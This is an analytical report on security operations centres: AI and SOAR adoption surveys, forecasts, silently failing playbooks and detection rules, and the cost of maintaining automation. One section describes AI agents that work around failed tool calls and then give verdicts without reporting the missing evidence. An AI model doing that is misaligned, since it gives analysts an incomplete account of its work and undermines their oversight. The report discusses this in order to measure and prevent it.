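SOCs' plans for the next year are a poor guide to what they do. In the 2025 SANS survey, 24% of respondents had a cloud-based SOC and 29% expected to have one within 12 months. In 2026, the share with one was still 24%, and 34% expected to have one a year later. Crowley says planned moves to the cloud have exceeded actual moves for three surveys in a row. He blames unresolved questions about where data may be stored, who can run the new tools and how to connect them to systems that will stay on company premises.

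AI followed a similar pattern for a while. In 2023, 21% of SANS respondents planned to deploy AI or machine learning. A year later only 11% did, yet the share that had deployed it or were deploying it had barely changed. SOCs were adopting AI more slowly than they had planned. In the 2024 survey, Crowley guessed from this pause that everyone who wanted AI already had it "and the rest have decided to pass". By 2026, 79% were using it. The questions differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the guess was clearly wrong.

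The 2026 maturity report from SOC-CMM, a model that SOCs use to assess themselves, draws on answers from about 200 SOCs, collected between late January and mid-March (The Hacker News, 2026). About 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% said good value, and 71% said some value or none.

The 71% is weaker evidence of failure than it appears, because the article combines answers of "some value" with answers of "no value." The answers are also opinions, and a SOC could be pleased with an agent that misses attacks or disappointed with one that saves an hour a day.

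Conifers, which sells an AI platform for SOCs, contributed the article. It claims that the satisfied 10% connect their agents across every stage of security work, which is also how it describes its own product, but it cites no survey result for this. The article's other figures are more useful. About 65% of the SOCs used AI without customising it, and Conifers says this group reported the least value. "Lack of best practices" grew as an obstacle by 17% over the year, while complaints about budgets and management support fell. Processes scored 2.3 out of 5 for maturity, against 2.7 for technology. Weak processes had also been a problem for SOAR. In the hype cycle that dropped SOAR, Laske and colleagues warned that AI agents also need goals, boundaries and rules that organisations often haven't written down.

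The same report found that use of AI agents grew by 118% in a year, but the article doesn't give the starting level. That could be a rise from 2% of the market to just over 4%, or from 20% to 44%. SOC-CMM's *SOC Maturity Report 2026 outcomes* calls the comparison with the previous year "relatively short term".

### Why adoption figures range from 1% to 79%

Gartner's own figures for the adoption of AI agents in security vary widely. In a 2025 survey quoted in MSSP Alert's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025*, 42% of cybersecurity leaders said their organisations were piloting or using AI agents to detect and respond to threats, and another 46% planned to start the next year. Yet Dropzone AI reports that Gartner's 2026 hype cycle puts AI SOC agents at 1% to 5% of their potential market. That figure covers only separate systems that work across a SOC's tools. AI assistants built into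 existing products are at 20% to 50%. Gartner says that many features sold as agents are really assistants, so a leader using one of them could in good faith report using an agent.

The hype cycle measures attention more than use. Dropzone AI says AI SOC agents were at the first stage, the Innovation Trigger, in 2025 and reached the Peak of Inflated Expectations in 2026. A company announcement on Business Wire placed them at the peak already in 2025. Both sources put market penetration at 1% to 5%, so attention rose without a visible jump in use, although use could have doubled within that range.

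The highest adoption figures count any use of AI. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* reports that generative AI plays a role in 77% of "security stacks", the sets of tools that organisations use for security. Darktrace, which sells AI security products, warns that some respondents may be confusing different types of AI.

Among organisations in general, 17% have deployed AI agents and more than 60% expect to within two years, according to a survey of technology executives reported in Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*. Gartner says this is the steepest planned rise of any new technology in the survey. The figures don't separate pilots from agents in production, but Gartner says most deployments are narrow in scope.

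| Figure | Source | What counted as adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | Crowley, practitioners, 2026 | Using any AI or machine learning tool |
| 77% | Darktrace, 2026 | Generative AI somewhere in the security tools |
| 42% | Gartner survey in MSSP Alert, 2025 | Piloting or using agents for detection and response |
| 36% | Crowley, practitioners, 2026 | AI as a defined part of SOC operations |
| 17% | Gartner, all industries, 2026 | Having deployed AI agents |
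| 1–5% | Gartner estimate in Dropzone AI, 2026 | Using a separate AI SOC agent |

Few of these figures contradict one another. For example, a SOC whose analysts paste suspicious commands into a chatbot belongs in the first row and perhaps no other. Even the 36% figure doesn't measure how often anyone uses the tools, since a workflow can include an AI summary that analysts ignore.

If all the organisations in the 2025 Gartner survey had carried out their plans, 88% would be piloting or using agents for detection and response by the end of 2026. In the SANS survey of June 2026, only 79% of practitioners used AI of any kind. The comparison is rough because the samples differ and the year had six months left, but adoption of agents seems to have fallen behind plans, as it did with cloud-based SOCs.

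### What Gartner forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Gartner's most quoted forecast about AI SOC agents is that by 2028, 70% of large SOCs will pilot them, but only 15% will achieve measurable improvements "without structured evaluation" (*Validate the Promises of AI SOC Agents With These Key Questions*, October 2025).

Vendors tend to leave out the condition that the forecast applies to SOCs that skip evaluation. Prophet Security's *Most AI SOC Agents Won't Deliver on Their Promises* offers the report under the line "Only 15% will see results". The forecast covers only large SOCs that skip evaluation, and it refers to "measurable improvements" rather than "results". Prophet Security's *Not Every AI SOC Agent Delivers on the Promise* presents the forecast more carefully, offering the same report without the numbers in its headline.

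The full version is still hard to score. It gives no success rate for SOCs that evaluate their agents. The 15% could refer to all large SOCs or only to those that run a pilot, in which case about one large SOC in ten would improve measurably without structured evaluation. It is also unclear how a SOC could show measurable improvement without some form of evaluation. The most sensible reading is that many SOCs will buy agents and never find out whether they work.

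Another forecast has a similar problem. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2028, organisations "effectively deploying AI" in their SOCs will have 30% fewer incidents that a person needs to handle. If an organisation falls short, Gartner could say that it didn't deploy AI effectively. Gartner also predicts that 30% of SOC leaders will have failed to get generative AI into production by 2027 because its output contains errors and invented facts (Nation Thailand, *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?*). This prediction is easier to test. SOAR's record suggests, however, that missing procedures and a lack of staff will stop more projects than bad output will.

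### Predictions to check in 2027 and 2028

SOAR's history suggests that SOCs will be quick to test and buy AI agents, slower to use them in daily work, and slower still to measure the benefit. The probabilities below are rough judgements. They take into account that AI has often exceeded forecasts, which matters most for predictions about purchases.

1. In the 2027 SANS survey, fewer than half of practitioners will say that AI is a defined part of SOC operations (70%). The share was 36% in 2026, so it would have to rise by 14 points to reach half. The previous year's rise was somewhere between six and 22 points, so that could happen, but SOCs tend to change their procedures slowly. A result above 60% would be strong evidence that AI is escaping SOAR's pattern.

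2. The same survey will find fewer than 30% of respondents with a cloud-based SOC, although 34% expected to have one by then (80%). This has little to do with AI, but it tests whether SOCs' plans still outrun their actions.

3. In SOC-CMM's 2027 report, fewer than 20% of SOCs will say that AI delivers excellent value (80%). Better models should push the figure up from 10%, but most SOCs use AI off the shelf and say they lack established practices to follow.

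4. By mid-2028, fewer than 60% of organisations in Gartner's survey of technology executives will have deployed AI agents (65%). This is the least certain of the predictions about use, because a software update can add an agent to a product that a company already owns. If Gartner counts those, the plans could come true without much change in how people work.

5. By the end of 2028, a larger technology company will have bought Dropzone AI or Prophet Security (65%). Splunk completed its purchase of Phantom about two years after Phantom launched its product, and Palo Alto Networks bought Demisto after about three. Large vendors have the same reason to buy makers of AI SOC agents, although they may find it cheaper to build their own.

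6. At least 70% of large SOCs will have piloted an AI agent by the end of 2028, as Gartner predicts (85%), but nobody will have published a count of measured improvements good enough to score the 15% (75%). Pilots are easy to count in a survey. A count of improvements would need many SOCs to have recorded their performance before the agent arrived, and few vendors or buyers have much reason to publish a disappointing result.

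## Why playbooks and detection rules stop working

A playbook or detection rule that passes every test when a SOC switches it on can still stop working later, because it depends on other tools, the data they send and how much its author foresaw. Some faults produce an error message, but others are silent failures, which stop automation from doing its job without any notice. If a playbook requests a file's reputation from another tool and gets no response, the step fails and the run shows an error. A detection rule raises alerts only when log data match it. If the data stop arriving, it raises no alerts, which is also what happens when nobody is attacking.

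### Steps that nobody wrote down

Playbooks have gaps from the start. In *How Ready is Your Ready?*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2022) followed playbooks from first draft to live use at two organisations that had never used any. The playbooks were instructions for people, so the researchers could ask the users how they had coped with the gaps.

Twelve employees, who averaged more than ten years' experience, each wrote two playbooks, one for password-guessing attacks and one for the misuse of a valid account. They followed two frameworks supported by the US government, and needed 33 minutes per playbook with one and 42 with the other. Outside experts judged 11 of the 24 playbooks not detailed enough for real incidents. More experienced employees did not write noticeably more accurate playbooks.

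Many of the missing steps were things an expert does without thinking. One playbook covered alerts from a decoy account, which no employee needs for work, so any login suggests an attacker. But administrators sometimes log in to such accounts to keep them from expiring, and the playbook had no step to check for that. Other playbooks automated too much. Several would have disabled accounts during a password-guessing attack, which could lock out the administrators who had to respond.

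One of the organisations then put two high-scoring playbooks into use, and an insider working with the researchers staged three attacks without warning the staff. In the first, a script tried 50 times to log in to two accounts. Two experienced defenders noticed within 12 minutes and traced the source within an hour. They mostly credited their own experience, and one said that at some point looking at the playbook "just slowed me down". A junior technician missed the alert on the dashboard at least 19 times over two weeks, and later said that the dashboard was new and it wasn't clear how an alert would differ from normal data. In the second exercise, the same technician never noticed the attack, and the researchers ended the exercise after 11 days.

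The staff rewrote the playbooks with exact commands, click-by-click instructions and lists of people to inform, and managers encouraged juniors to ask for help. In the third exercise, two juniors, one of whom had joined two weeks earlier, noticed the attack within five minutes and dealt with it in 90 and 104 minutes. Only five people took part in this half of the study, the third attack was of the same kind as the second, and several things had changed at once. We therefore can't tell whether the detail, the practice or the mentoring helped most. The first two exercises are more informative about automation, because experts could use a thin playbook by filling its gaps from memory, which a SOAR system running the same steps can't do.

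A year later, the organisation had written seven more playbooks and staff were practising with them every month. But they had been too busy to repeat the surprise exercise that had exposed the gaps in the first two playbooks.

Downloading a ready-made playbook doesn't avoid the problem. In *Do You Play It by the Books?*, Schlette, Empl and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,221 playbooks published by SOAR vendors, government agencies and others, surveyed 147 people who work in security, and interviewed nine. They concluded that organisations couldn't use the published playbooks as they were, because each organisation has its own tools, ticketing system and chain of command. One interviewee said published playbooks "never fit the organizational context". Of the survey respondents, 40% used playbooks from outside, and all of that group had modified them.

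Every local detail that a team adds can also go out of date. A company that expands into another country may have to report incidents to that country's regulator, and a playbook without that step will still run to the end and appear to have worked. A playbook can fail just as quietly on an unforeseen attack. A well-designed playbook hands an attack that fits none of its branches to an analyst, but it closes the alert if the attack happens to fit a branch meant for harmless activity.

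### When another tool changes

Schlette and colleagues also sorted the 16,821 steps in their collection by purpose. Countermeasures against an attack made up 5.5% of the steps, and investigation made up 27.5%. More than half managed the workflow itself or extracted, filtered and reformatted data. Steps like these often depend on the exact names and formats in other tools' output.

If the reputation service in the phishing example renames its "score" field to "risk_score", a playbook that requires the old field stops with an error, while one that doesn't reads a blank and carries on as if the link had no bad reputation. In Palo Alto Networks' playbook, the email would then probably reach an analyst as undetermined, so the fault would waste time but do little harm. A playbook that automatically closed low-scoring emails would start closing malicious ones.

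When a field is renamed, a detection rule that uses it usually stops working without raising an error, because a condition that compares an empty field with a value is never true. *KQL Detection of the Week* (Hanley, 2026) reviewed 22 detections written in the query language of Microsoft's security products. More than half depended on a column, event type, risk score or link field that might not exist in a given organisation, and would fail silently without it. One detection for phishing through Microsoft Teams matched two tables on a field that, according to the accompanying brief, was not filled in. Hanley's pick of the week was a detection that checks whether the data it uses are present.

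A changed interface is easier to notice because a request in the old format normally returns an error. But there is no error when the format stays the same and only the meaning of the data changes. For example, if a service changes its scores from a scale of 0 to 100 to a scale of 0 to 10, a playbook that treats anything above 50 as malicious will no longer flag anything.

Lost connections also tend to be visible when the playbook makes the request, because the step reports an error if a password expires or the network fails. Some of the published playbooks test connections to other tools, such as Microsoft Teams, which can reveal a broken connection before an incident does.

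Even rare errors add up over a long playbook. If a playbook makes twelve calls to other tools, each call succeeds 99% of the time, and failures are independent, all twelve calls will succeed in about 89% of runs (0.99^12). A team that runs the playbook 100 times a day would have about 11 failed runs to look at. For 99% of runs to succeed, each call would need to succeed about 99.92% of the time.

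Retrying helps a lot with brief outages. If the playbook repeats each failed call once, and the second attempt also has a 99% chance of success, it will finish about 99.9% of its runs. But a retry can't fix an expired password or a renamed field, which will cause the same failure every time until somebody repairs it. Failures also aren't independent. When one tool goes down, every playbook that uses it fails at once, so a team may see no errors for weeks and then a hundred in a morning. Laboratory tests are a poor guide to these failures. Bridges and colleagues, for example, tested SOAR tools without internet access.

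The 89% also measures only whether the calls succeed, so a playbook that reads a blank score and closes a malicious email still counts as a completed run.

### When data stop arriving

A server's logs may stop because someone retired the server, an update turned off logging, or an attacker disabled it. All three look the same in the SIEM. To notice the difference, a SOC needs a separate alarm for missing data and an up-to-date list of the machines that should be sending it.

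Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had a similar blind spot when attackers stole data from it in 2017. It used devices to decrypt web traffic so that its security tools could inspect it. Each device needed a valid certificate, a digital credential with an expiry date. The certificate for one web system expired on 31 January 2016. By default, the device kept passing traffic through, but the security tools could no longer read it.

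Equifax could not see data leaving during the attack because a certificate had been expired for 19 months, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach*. The company had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

The fault was silent because the device let traffic through by default when its certificate expired. If it had blocked traffic, the website would have stopped working and someone would probably have fixed it the same day. A manufacturer might choose to let traffic through because it keeps the business running.

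Somebody at Equifax did notice the problem. Security Boulevard's *Equifax Data Breach Could Have Been Entirely Preventable* (2018) quotes a 20 January 2017 entry in the company's internal tracker of security weaknesses, recording that the devices were missing certificates, "limiting visibility to web-based attacks". The certificate had expired almost a year earlier, and the blind spot lasted at least six more months. An alarm for missing data would have helped only if someone had the job of responding to it.

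### How many detection rules can never fire

CardinalOps sells software for finding and repairing broken detection rules. Since 2021 it has published the average share of rules in working SIEMs that can never fire. In the first count, the share was 25%, and the organisations were unaware of it (BetaNews, *Poor SIEM configuration puts enterprises at risk*, 2021). The share fell to 15% in 2022 (BetaNews, *Enterprise SIEMs fall short on detecting attacks*) and 12% in 2023 (eSecurity Planet, *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 76 Percent of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*), rose above 18% in 2024 (Security Boulevard, *We Love What's Broken … Yes, This Of Course Means SIEM!*), and fell to 13% in 2025 (BetaNews, *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques*).

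These figures don't show a trend, because the samples changed. CardinalOps examined more than 4,000 rules for *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 76% of All MITRE ATT&CK Techniques Used by Adversaries* (2023). The next year it examined 3,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report finds enterprise SIEM tools are underperforming in cyberthreat detection* (2024), and in 2025 more than 13,000. The apparent improvement from 18% to 13% could therefore come from adding better-run SIEMs to the sample. CardinalOps also benefits when the problem looks large. But the causes hardly vary from year to year. Log sources don't send the required data, and fields are missing or the SIEM extracts them wrongly.

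CardinalOps doesn't seem to have published a figure for 2026. *Cribl Acquires CardinalOps In Move To Expand Into Security Operations* (Whiting, 2026) reported in July that the data company Cribl was buying CardinalOps.

A broken rule is hard to spot because most working rules rarely lead to tickets either. In the 2021 count, 15% of rules led to 95% of the tickets that SOCs handled. Suppose a SOC has 200 rules and handles 1,000 tickets a month. At those proportions, 170 of the rules would together lead to only 50 tickets a month, or about one per rule every three or four months. If one of them broke, it could go half a year without producing a ticket before anyone had reason to suspect a fault.

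The closest thing to a 2026 figure comes from Conifers. It assessed 14,652 detections among its own customers and found that 47% of those in the average organisation needed attention, according to Markovic (2026), in *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*. Conifers sorted the faults into five groups:

- errors in the rule's logic, such as a condition that can never be true
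- data that stopped flowing, changed format or never arrived
- queries that search the wrong table
- duplicates of other detections
- detections that fire so often that analysts ignore them

The 47% isn't comparable with CardinalOps's 13% because it includes duplicates and noisy detections, which still fire. It also covers detections built into email, cloud and other security products, whose logic the customer often can't see or change. But all five kinds appeared as "deployed" on the customers' dashboards, so a manager who counts deployed rules would count broken ones too.

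Many attacks go undetected because nobody wrote a rule for them. In 2025, SIEMs had rules for 21% of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers work, although they already collected enough data to detect over 90%. Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques* adds that they covered only four of the ten techniques that attackers used most. The danger is somewhat smaller than the 21% suggests, since no organisation needs a SIEM rule for everything in the catalogue. When Conifers counted only the techniques relevant to each customer and included detections outside the SIEM, average coverage was 64%. About a third of the relevant techniques still had no reliable detection, and a failure to foresee them can't explain this because they were already in a public catalogue.

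Testing rules before release catches only some of these faults. Of 307 practitioners surveyed for *The State of Detection Engineering Report 2026* (2026), by SANS and Anvilogic, which sells detection engineering tools, 42% had connected their rules to an automated pipeline for testing and releasing changes. Such a pipeline usually runs when someone edits a rule, so it can miss unedited rules that break because a field was renamed. Finding those faults requires regular tests of rules already in use, and repairing them takes staff time.

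### What agents repair, keep and add

An AI agent should cope with most renamed fields and unforeseen cases, as a capable newcomer would. It will also know many of the commands that an experienced defender in the study by Stevens and colleagues had to look up during an attack. But it won't know that an administrator logs in to the decoy account every few months unless someone has written that down.

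Agents triggered by alerts don't solve the problem of dead rules, because dead rules produce no alerts. An agent reading alerts from Equifax's inspection tools would have missed whatever the tools missed. Scattered data will also hold agents back. In TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), 49% of respondents named data that was too scattered and hard to put into a common format as one of the biggest barriers to AI in the SOC.

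A SOC could instead use agents to check its detection rules. An agent could imitate each attack harmlessly once a week and check whether the right rule fires, or compare the fields each rule needs with the data that arrived yesterday. At Equifax, it could have read the tracker and kept reopening the ticket about the certificates. Few teams had the staff to do this by hand for hundreds of rules, and with agents it takes much less staff time. Conifers argues for AI that finds and fixes such gaps, and CardinalOps sells AI agents for detection work. Both companies have an obvious interest in promoting this use, but it seems the most promising way to use agents against silent failure. It depends on whether SOCs will let agents do the work. In the survey by SANS and Anvilogic, 83% of practitioners used AI tools, but only 42% trusted them for core work such as tuning detections.

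Agents can also turn visible faults into silent ones. Suppose an agent makes 30 calls to other tools in an investigation, and each succeeds 99% of the time. About 26% of investigations will have at least one failed call, so a playbook that stops at the first error will finish only about 74% of them. If the agent can work around nine in ten of those failures, it will get all its evidence in about 97%. In the other 3%, the playbook would have shown an error, but the agent may reach a verdict without the missing evidence. Unless the agent reports that it couldn't get the login history, for example, an analyst can't tell from the verdict that anything is missing. Developers can prevent this with ordinary software that records every failed call and stops the agent from closing an alert when required evidence is missing.

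Agents may also give different answers to the same alert, while a playbook's answer changes only if its inputs do. Suppose two agents are each right 90% of the time, but one always fails on the same alerts and the other has a 10% chance of failing on any alert. A SOC can learn which alerts the first agent gets wrong and send those to people. The second agent's mistakes could occur on any alert, and an analyst who reruns a failed case will probably get the right answer without learning what went wrong.

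But repetition can remove random mistakes. If the second agent examines each alert three times and takes the majority verdict, it will be right about 97% of the time, provided that its errors are independent. Repetition won't help the first agent. A buyer choosing between agents therefore needs to know how often each one gives different verdicts on the same alert, as well as its average accuracy.

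*Prepare Your SOC for AI* proposes running one alert twenty times, but even that may be too few runs to measure an agent's consistency. An agent that departs from its usual verdict 5% of the time would give twenty identical answers in about 36% of such tests. Running many different alerts a few times each would reveal more, since an agent's verdicts are likely to vary more on hard alerts than on easy ones.

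Model updates can cause a silent failure that playbooks didn't have. When a vendor replaces the model behind an agent, the new one will probably be better on average, but it may misjudge some alerts that the old one got right. No error appears, because the verdict arrives in the same format as before. A SOC can check for these mistakes by rerunning a few hundred old alerts with known answers after each update. This only works if the vendor announces its updates and the SOC knows the right answers, which old tickets often don't record.

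Finally, an agent can be wrong and sound convincing. A playbook's bad verdict is usually just a score or a branch, while an agent's comes with a plausible explanation. The *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) from Elastic, which sells a SIEM, calls an analyst who trusts a tool a bigger risk than a bad tool, though this is a slogan rather than a measurement. Explanations can also help, because an analyst can check whether a login that the agent cites really happened. The junior technician who missed an alert 19 times was looking at a dashboard and couldn't tell an alert from normal data. A plain sentence saying that someone was guessing passwords might have been enough for the technician to notice.

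### Forecasts for rules and agents

Agents will probably reduce the visible faults in playbooks and detection rules faster than organisations find the silent ones, because visible faults produce error messages that give someone a reason to act. The probabilities are again rough judgements.

1. The next published count of at least 1,000 detection rules in working SIEMs will find that 8% or more can never fire (80%). CardinalOps never found less than 12%, but agents are making it cheaper to check. A figure below 5% would suggest that SOCs have begun to test their rules routinely.

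2. In the next survey by SANS and Anvilogic, more practitioners will trust AI for core detection work than will have an automated pipeline for their rules (75%). Both figures were 42% in 2026. Better models can raise trust without any effort from the SOC, while a pipeline takes time and skills that many teams say they lack.

3. When independent researchers first cut AI SOC agents off from a data source without warning, the agents will give a verdict without mentioning the missing evidence in at least a tenth of the affected cases (65%). Vendors could fix this easily, so the result may depend on whether they expect the test.

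4. By the end of 2027, at most one of Microsoft, Dropzone AI and Prophet Security will have published how often its agent changes its verdict when it sees the same alert again (85%). Customers could measure this themselves, but most will probably ask only about accuracy and speed.

5. By the end of 2028, a company or government will have published an account of a breach in which an AI agent dismissed a genuine alert as harmless (75%). If so, the account will list missing or outdated information among the causes (65%).

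## The work of keeping automation running

After a SOC installs a SOAR product, its staff have to repair broken playbooks, connect new tools, adjust playbooks as procedures change, test and document them, and train a successor when the engineer who built them leaves. Buyers often leave this work out of their plans. Prophet Security, which sells AI agents to replace playbooks, describes the usual business case in *SOAR playbooks* (2026): multiply the time a playbook saves per run by the number of runs, then subtract the hours needed to build it. The company notes that buyers rarely count the hours needed to keep the playbook working.

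### Where the hours go

The work starts with integrations, even when the SOAR product comes with hundreds of them. Cisco's *Designing Security Automation Playbooks* (2023), written by engineers who had set up automation for several large SOCs, reports that the built-in integrations usually fell short. For example, a playbook should check whether a machine is already isolated before isolating it, but Phantom's integration for Cisco's own endpoint product was too limited, so teams that wanted this check had to write more code. Cisco does such work for customers, which gives it some reason to stress the gaps. Its engineers also found that users kept changing their requirements during playbook development.

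*IC-SECURE* (2023), a research paper on software that helps analysts write playbooks, notes that each new security tool requires analysts to create or update playbooks, even for alerts they already know how to handle. Yanek Korff, who wrote Expel's list of pitfalls, estimates that most security teams replace at least one product in each category about every four years. A SOC with eight categories of tool would therefore replace about two products a year.

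Some playbooks need tuning even though nothing has broken. In an example from Prophet Security, someone improves a detection rule so that 70% of its alerts are genuine, up from 30%. A playbook that automatically closes most of those alerts may now be closing alerts about real attacks, and the person who improved the rule may not know the playbook exists.

Testing a playbook takes longer than running it once. Cisco's engineers point out that a step that asks for approval can end in approval, refusal or no answer before the time limit, and the playbook needs a sensible next step for each.

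Documentation matters most when somebody leaves. Cisco's template has fields for a playbook's trigger, inputs, outputs and tools, but not for the reasons behind its design. According to Prophet Security, the engineer who built a playbook usually isn't the one maintaining it three years later, and the reasons for its branches tend to get lost. If a successor needed half a day to work out each of 60 playbooks, the handover would take six weeks of full-time work. Ollmann (2024), writing for IOActive, calls it "all too common" for teams to write a new playbook for an old threat because the earlier one is too hard to find and maintain. He advises SOCs to keep fewer than a dozen playbooks.

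This maintenance is a heavy burden for small teams. In his 2024 survey, Crowley found that the most common SOC size was two to ten people, so one full-time maintainer would be a tenth to half of the staff.

### What SOCs find hardest about SOAR

In SANS Institute's June 2024 survey, 68% of respondents named engineering effort among SOAR's most challenging attributes, 48% named software costs, and 40% named immature or poorly defined processes. These shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently pick several answers, and those who picked engineering effort did not necessarily consider it the biggest challenge. That answer also covers both deployment and maintenance, so the survey doesn't show how much of the effort comes after installation.

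When asked why they hadn't automated, 42% of respondents blamed a lack of budget, 41% a lack of technical skills, and only 29% a lack of management support. About 59% of organisations used more than ten security tools in their SOC, so many respondents also had a lot to connect.

Phishing response was the most commonly automated process, at 52% of organisations, ahead of vulnerability management (43%) and enrichment (42%). About 45% of organisations aimed to automate at least half of their incident response, and 35% aimed for at least three quarters. If those are separate groups, four in five organisations wanted to automate at least half of their response when only about half had automated the most common process.

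SANS's summary omits the number of respondents, and the largest share worked at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, where a dedicated engineer is hard to afford. Palo Alto Networks also had a commercial interest in the subject. Its staff joined the presenter at the launch event, SANS's *2024 State of Security Automation* (2024), and a hands-on session with its SOAR product followed. A SOAR seller gains little from a finding that SOAR takes a lot of engineering, though it can use the finding to promote an easier product.

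### A budget for repairs

A simple sum shows how repairs can fill a job:

hours a year = playbooks × integrations per playbook × breaking changes per integration per year × hours per repair

If a team runs 60 playbooks with five integrations each, and each integration has two breaking changes a year that take three hours each to repair, the team will spend 60 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 1,800 hours a year on repairs, or about the working time of one full-time engineer.

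These inputs are illustrative, and 60 playbooks is a lot. Prophet Security's *Top SOAR Playbook Use Cases* cites a poll by a Forrester analyst in which two-thirds of practitioners regularly used ten or fewer. Sixty is closer to the number at a company that runs security for others. Pierce (2025), in *My experience deploying Splunk SOAR in multi-client SOC*, reports building more than 50 from scratch for such a company.

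The rate of breaking changes is the weakest input. Zych, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *CCR*, cite a study of 2,224 published descriptions of web interfaces, in which 251 new versions broke something that had worked. In 87% of those versions, the provider had not first marked the old operation as due for removal. The study does not show how many breaks a SOC should expect in a year.

The calculation also assumes that every playbook has its own code for talking to each tool. Suppose instead that the 300 connections go to only 20 tools, and that the playbooks share one integration per tool. Engineers then have 40 breaking changes to repair instead of 600, and the repairs take 120 hours. They should still retest the 15 or so playbooks that use each repaired integration, which adds 150 hours at 15 minutes per playbook.

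Some changes will affect playbooks despite the shared integration. If a tool starts using a field for something else, each playbook that reads the field may need its own three-hour repair. The last row of the table assumes this happens with a quarter of changes.

| Case | Repair hours a year | Retesting hours a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 playbooks, separate connections | 1,800 | included in repairs | 1,800 |
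| 10 playbooks, separate connections | 300 | included in repairs | 300 |
| 60 playbooks, 20 shared integrations | 120 | 150 | 270 |
| The same, but a quarter of changes reach the playbooks | 570 | about 110 | about 680 |

Korff recommended this kind of sharing in 2019. In his design, an analyst or playbook requests a file, and an intermediate layer retrieves it from whichever product the company owns at the time. Most SOAR products include shared integrations, so a well-organised SOC should be nearer the lower totals, though custom code inside individual playbooks raises the total again.

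Maintenance work also arrives unevenly, which an average doesn't show. Prophet Security notes that one week of vendor releases can break three playbooks, while the weeks around it look idle. A manager who sees the idle weeks may give the engineer other duties, leaving nobody free when the next releases arrive.

### What maintainers and their advisers report

The 1,800 hours cover only repairs to SOAR. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), by the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partner agencies, gives a higher figure for the whole job. It tells organisations that run a SIEM or SOAR platform in-house to expect to dedicate "multiple staff" to configuration and maintenance full time. Continuing costs include licences, governance, continuous training, and hiring and keeping people with rare specialist skills. Setting up automated responses may also require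 lawyers, as well as developers who know how an action could affect the company's own products. The agencies warn that an expensive SOAR product may go unused if staff distrust automation or lack the expertise for it.

Forrester similarly estimated in 2022 that SOAR may need one or more full-time equivalents, depending on the number of tools, playbooks and uses. Neither Forrester nor the agencies sell SOAR or its replacements, and their estimates fit the budget reasonably well, but they don't explain how they arrived at them.

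Before anyone sold SOAR, Korff worked on the security team at America Online, which built its own software to connect its systems. He recalls that the software worked well but that "maintenance costs were heavy" because systems across the company kept changing. Expel sells managed security, so it benefits when running your own automation sounds hard, but Korff is describing trouble with a system his own team built.

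Sellers of AI agents describe the same problem more dramatically. Martin quotes Gorka Sadowski, who helped coin the term SOAR at Gartner, as saying that whenever a customer added a tool, a use case or an exception, the playbook team had to go back to work and the return on investment kept getting worse. D3 Security's *The SOAR Maintenance Tax* describes a typical customer that has quick wins in the first year. By the third, one of its engineers has become the platform's full-time owner, though no one planned it.

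In *An Insider's Guide To SOAR Adoption* (2023), Palo Alto Networks wrote that most organisations lacked the in-house expertise to direct a SOAR project, and that this had led to many unsuccessful deployments. The admission carries more weight because the company sells SOAR, though it was also offering to guide these organisations.

### What agents need

Prophet Security argues that upkeep mostly ends once there is no playbook to maintain. An agent does end the upkeep of the playbook's branches and much of the code that reads other tools' output, but it also needs upkeep of its own.

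Someone has to maintain the agent's instructions, including what it should treat as normal and when it should call in a person. D3 Security's list of things to maintain also includes tool settings, limits on what the agent may do and the documents it consults. A product with separate agents for triage, investigation and response may need all of these for each agent. If the company using the product moves its payroll to another provider, the instructions and documents have to change too, and outdated text produces no error message. D3 Security is criticising rival designs and presents its own product as free of this burden, but that product also needs current facts about the company using it.

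Test cases also need continuing work. Suppose a SOC keeps 300 old alerts with known answers to check its agent. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) surveyed 250 security leaders and practitioners and found a median investigation time of about 45 minutes. At that rate, establishing the answers would take 225 hours. If the model changes six times a year and each change alters 5% of the verdicts, analysts have to recheck 15 alerts each time, which takes about 68 hours a year. Replacing a third of the test set each year to keep up with new attacks adds 75 hours. After the first year, the total is roughly 140 hours a year, far less than the 1,800 for repairs. But a SOC may not assign anyone to this work, because the agent keeps running without it.

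A language model also costs money each time it reads an alert. If each investigation cost $1, investigating 100 alerts a day, the median in Kohgadai's survey, would cost $36,500 a year. Some large organisations pull the survey's average up to close to 1,000 alerts a day, which would cost about $365,000 a year. Prices per investigation will probably fall, but teams may respond by investigating more alerts. The bill does give teams a reason to fix useless detection rules, since one that fires 20 times a day would cost $7,300 a year.

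Many teams that built their own AI tools didn't keep them. In Kohgadai's survey, 72% of the organisations using AI in their SOC had tried to build their own tools, and 46% of those had since scrapped them, replaced them with a commercial product or never put them into use. Kohgadai directs product marketing at Prophet Security, which sells a commercial alternative. Only 40% of the respondents used AI, so the 46% is about 33 of 72 teams. It also combines different outcomes, since some teams may have been right both to build a useful prototype and to replace it when a better product came along.

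Upkeep is still a plausible cause. A commenter on Venture in Security writes that teams with AI prototypes soon have to update models, patch integrations and recheck the logic as their systems change. A vendor can spread that work over all its customers instead of doing it for one team, which is the same advantage that shared integrations have, on a larger scale.

### What AI can now build and repair

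The argument against this pessimism is that AI now does much of the engineering. Zych and colleagues built a pipeline that reads the published description of a security tool's interface and writes a connector for each operation, such as looking up a known weakness or creating a case. The pipeline combines ordinary code with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. It wrote 713 connectors for eight products for $18.60, less than three cents each.

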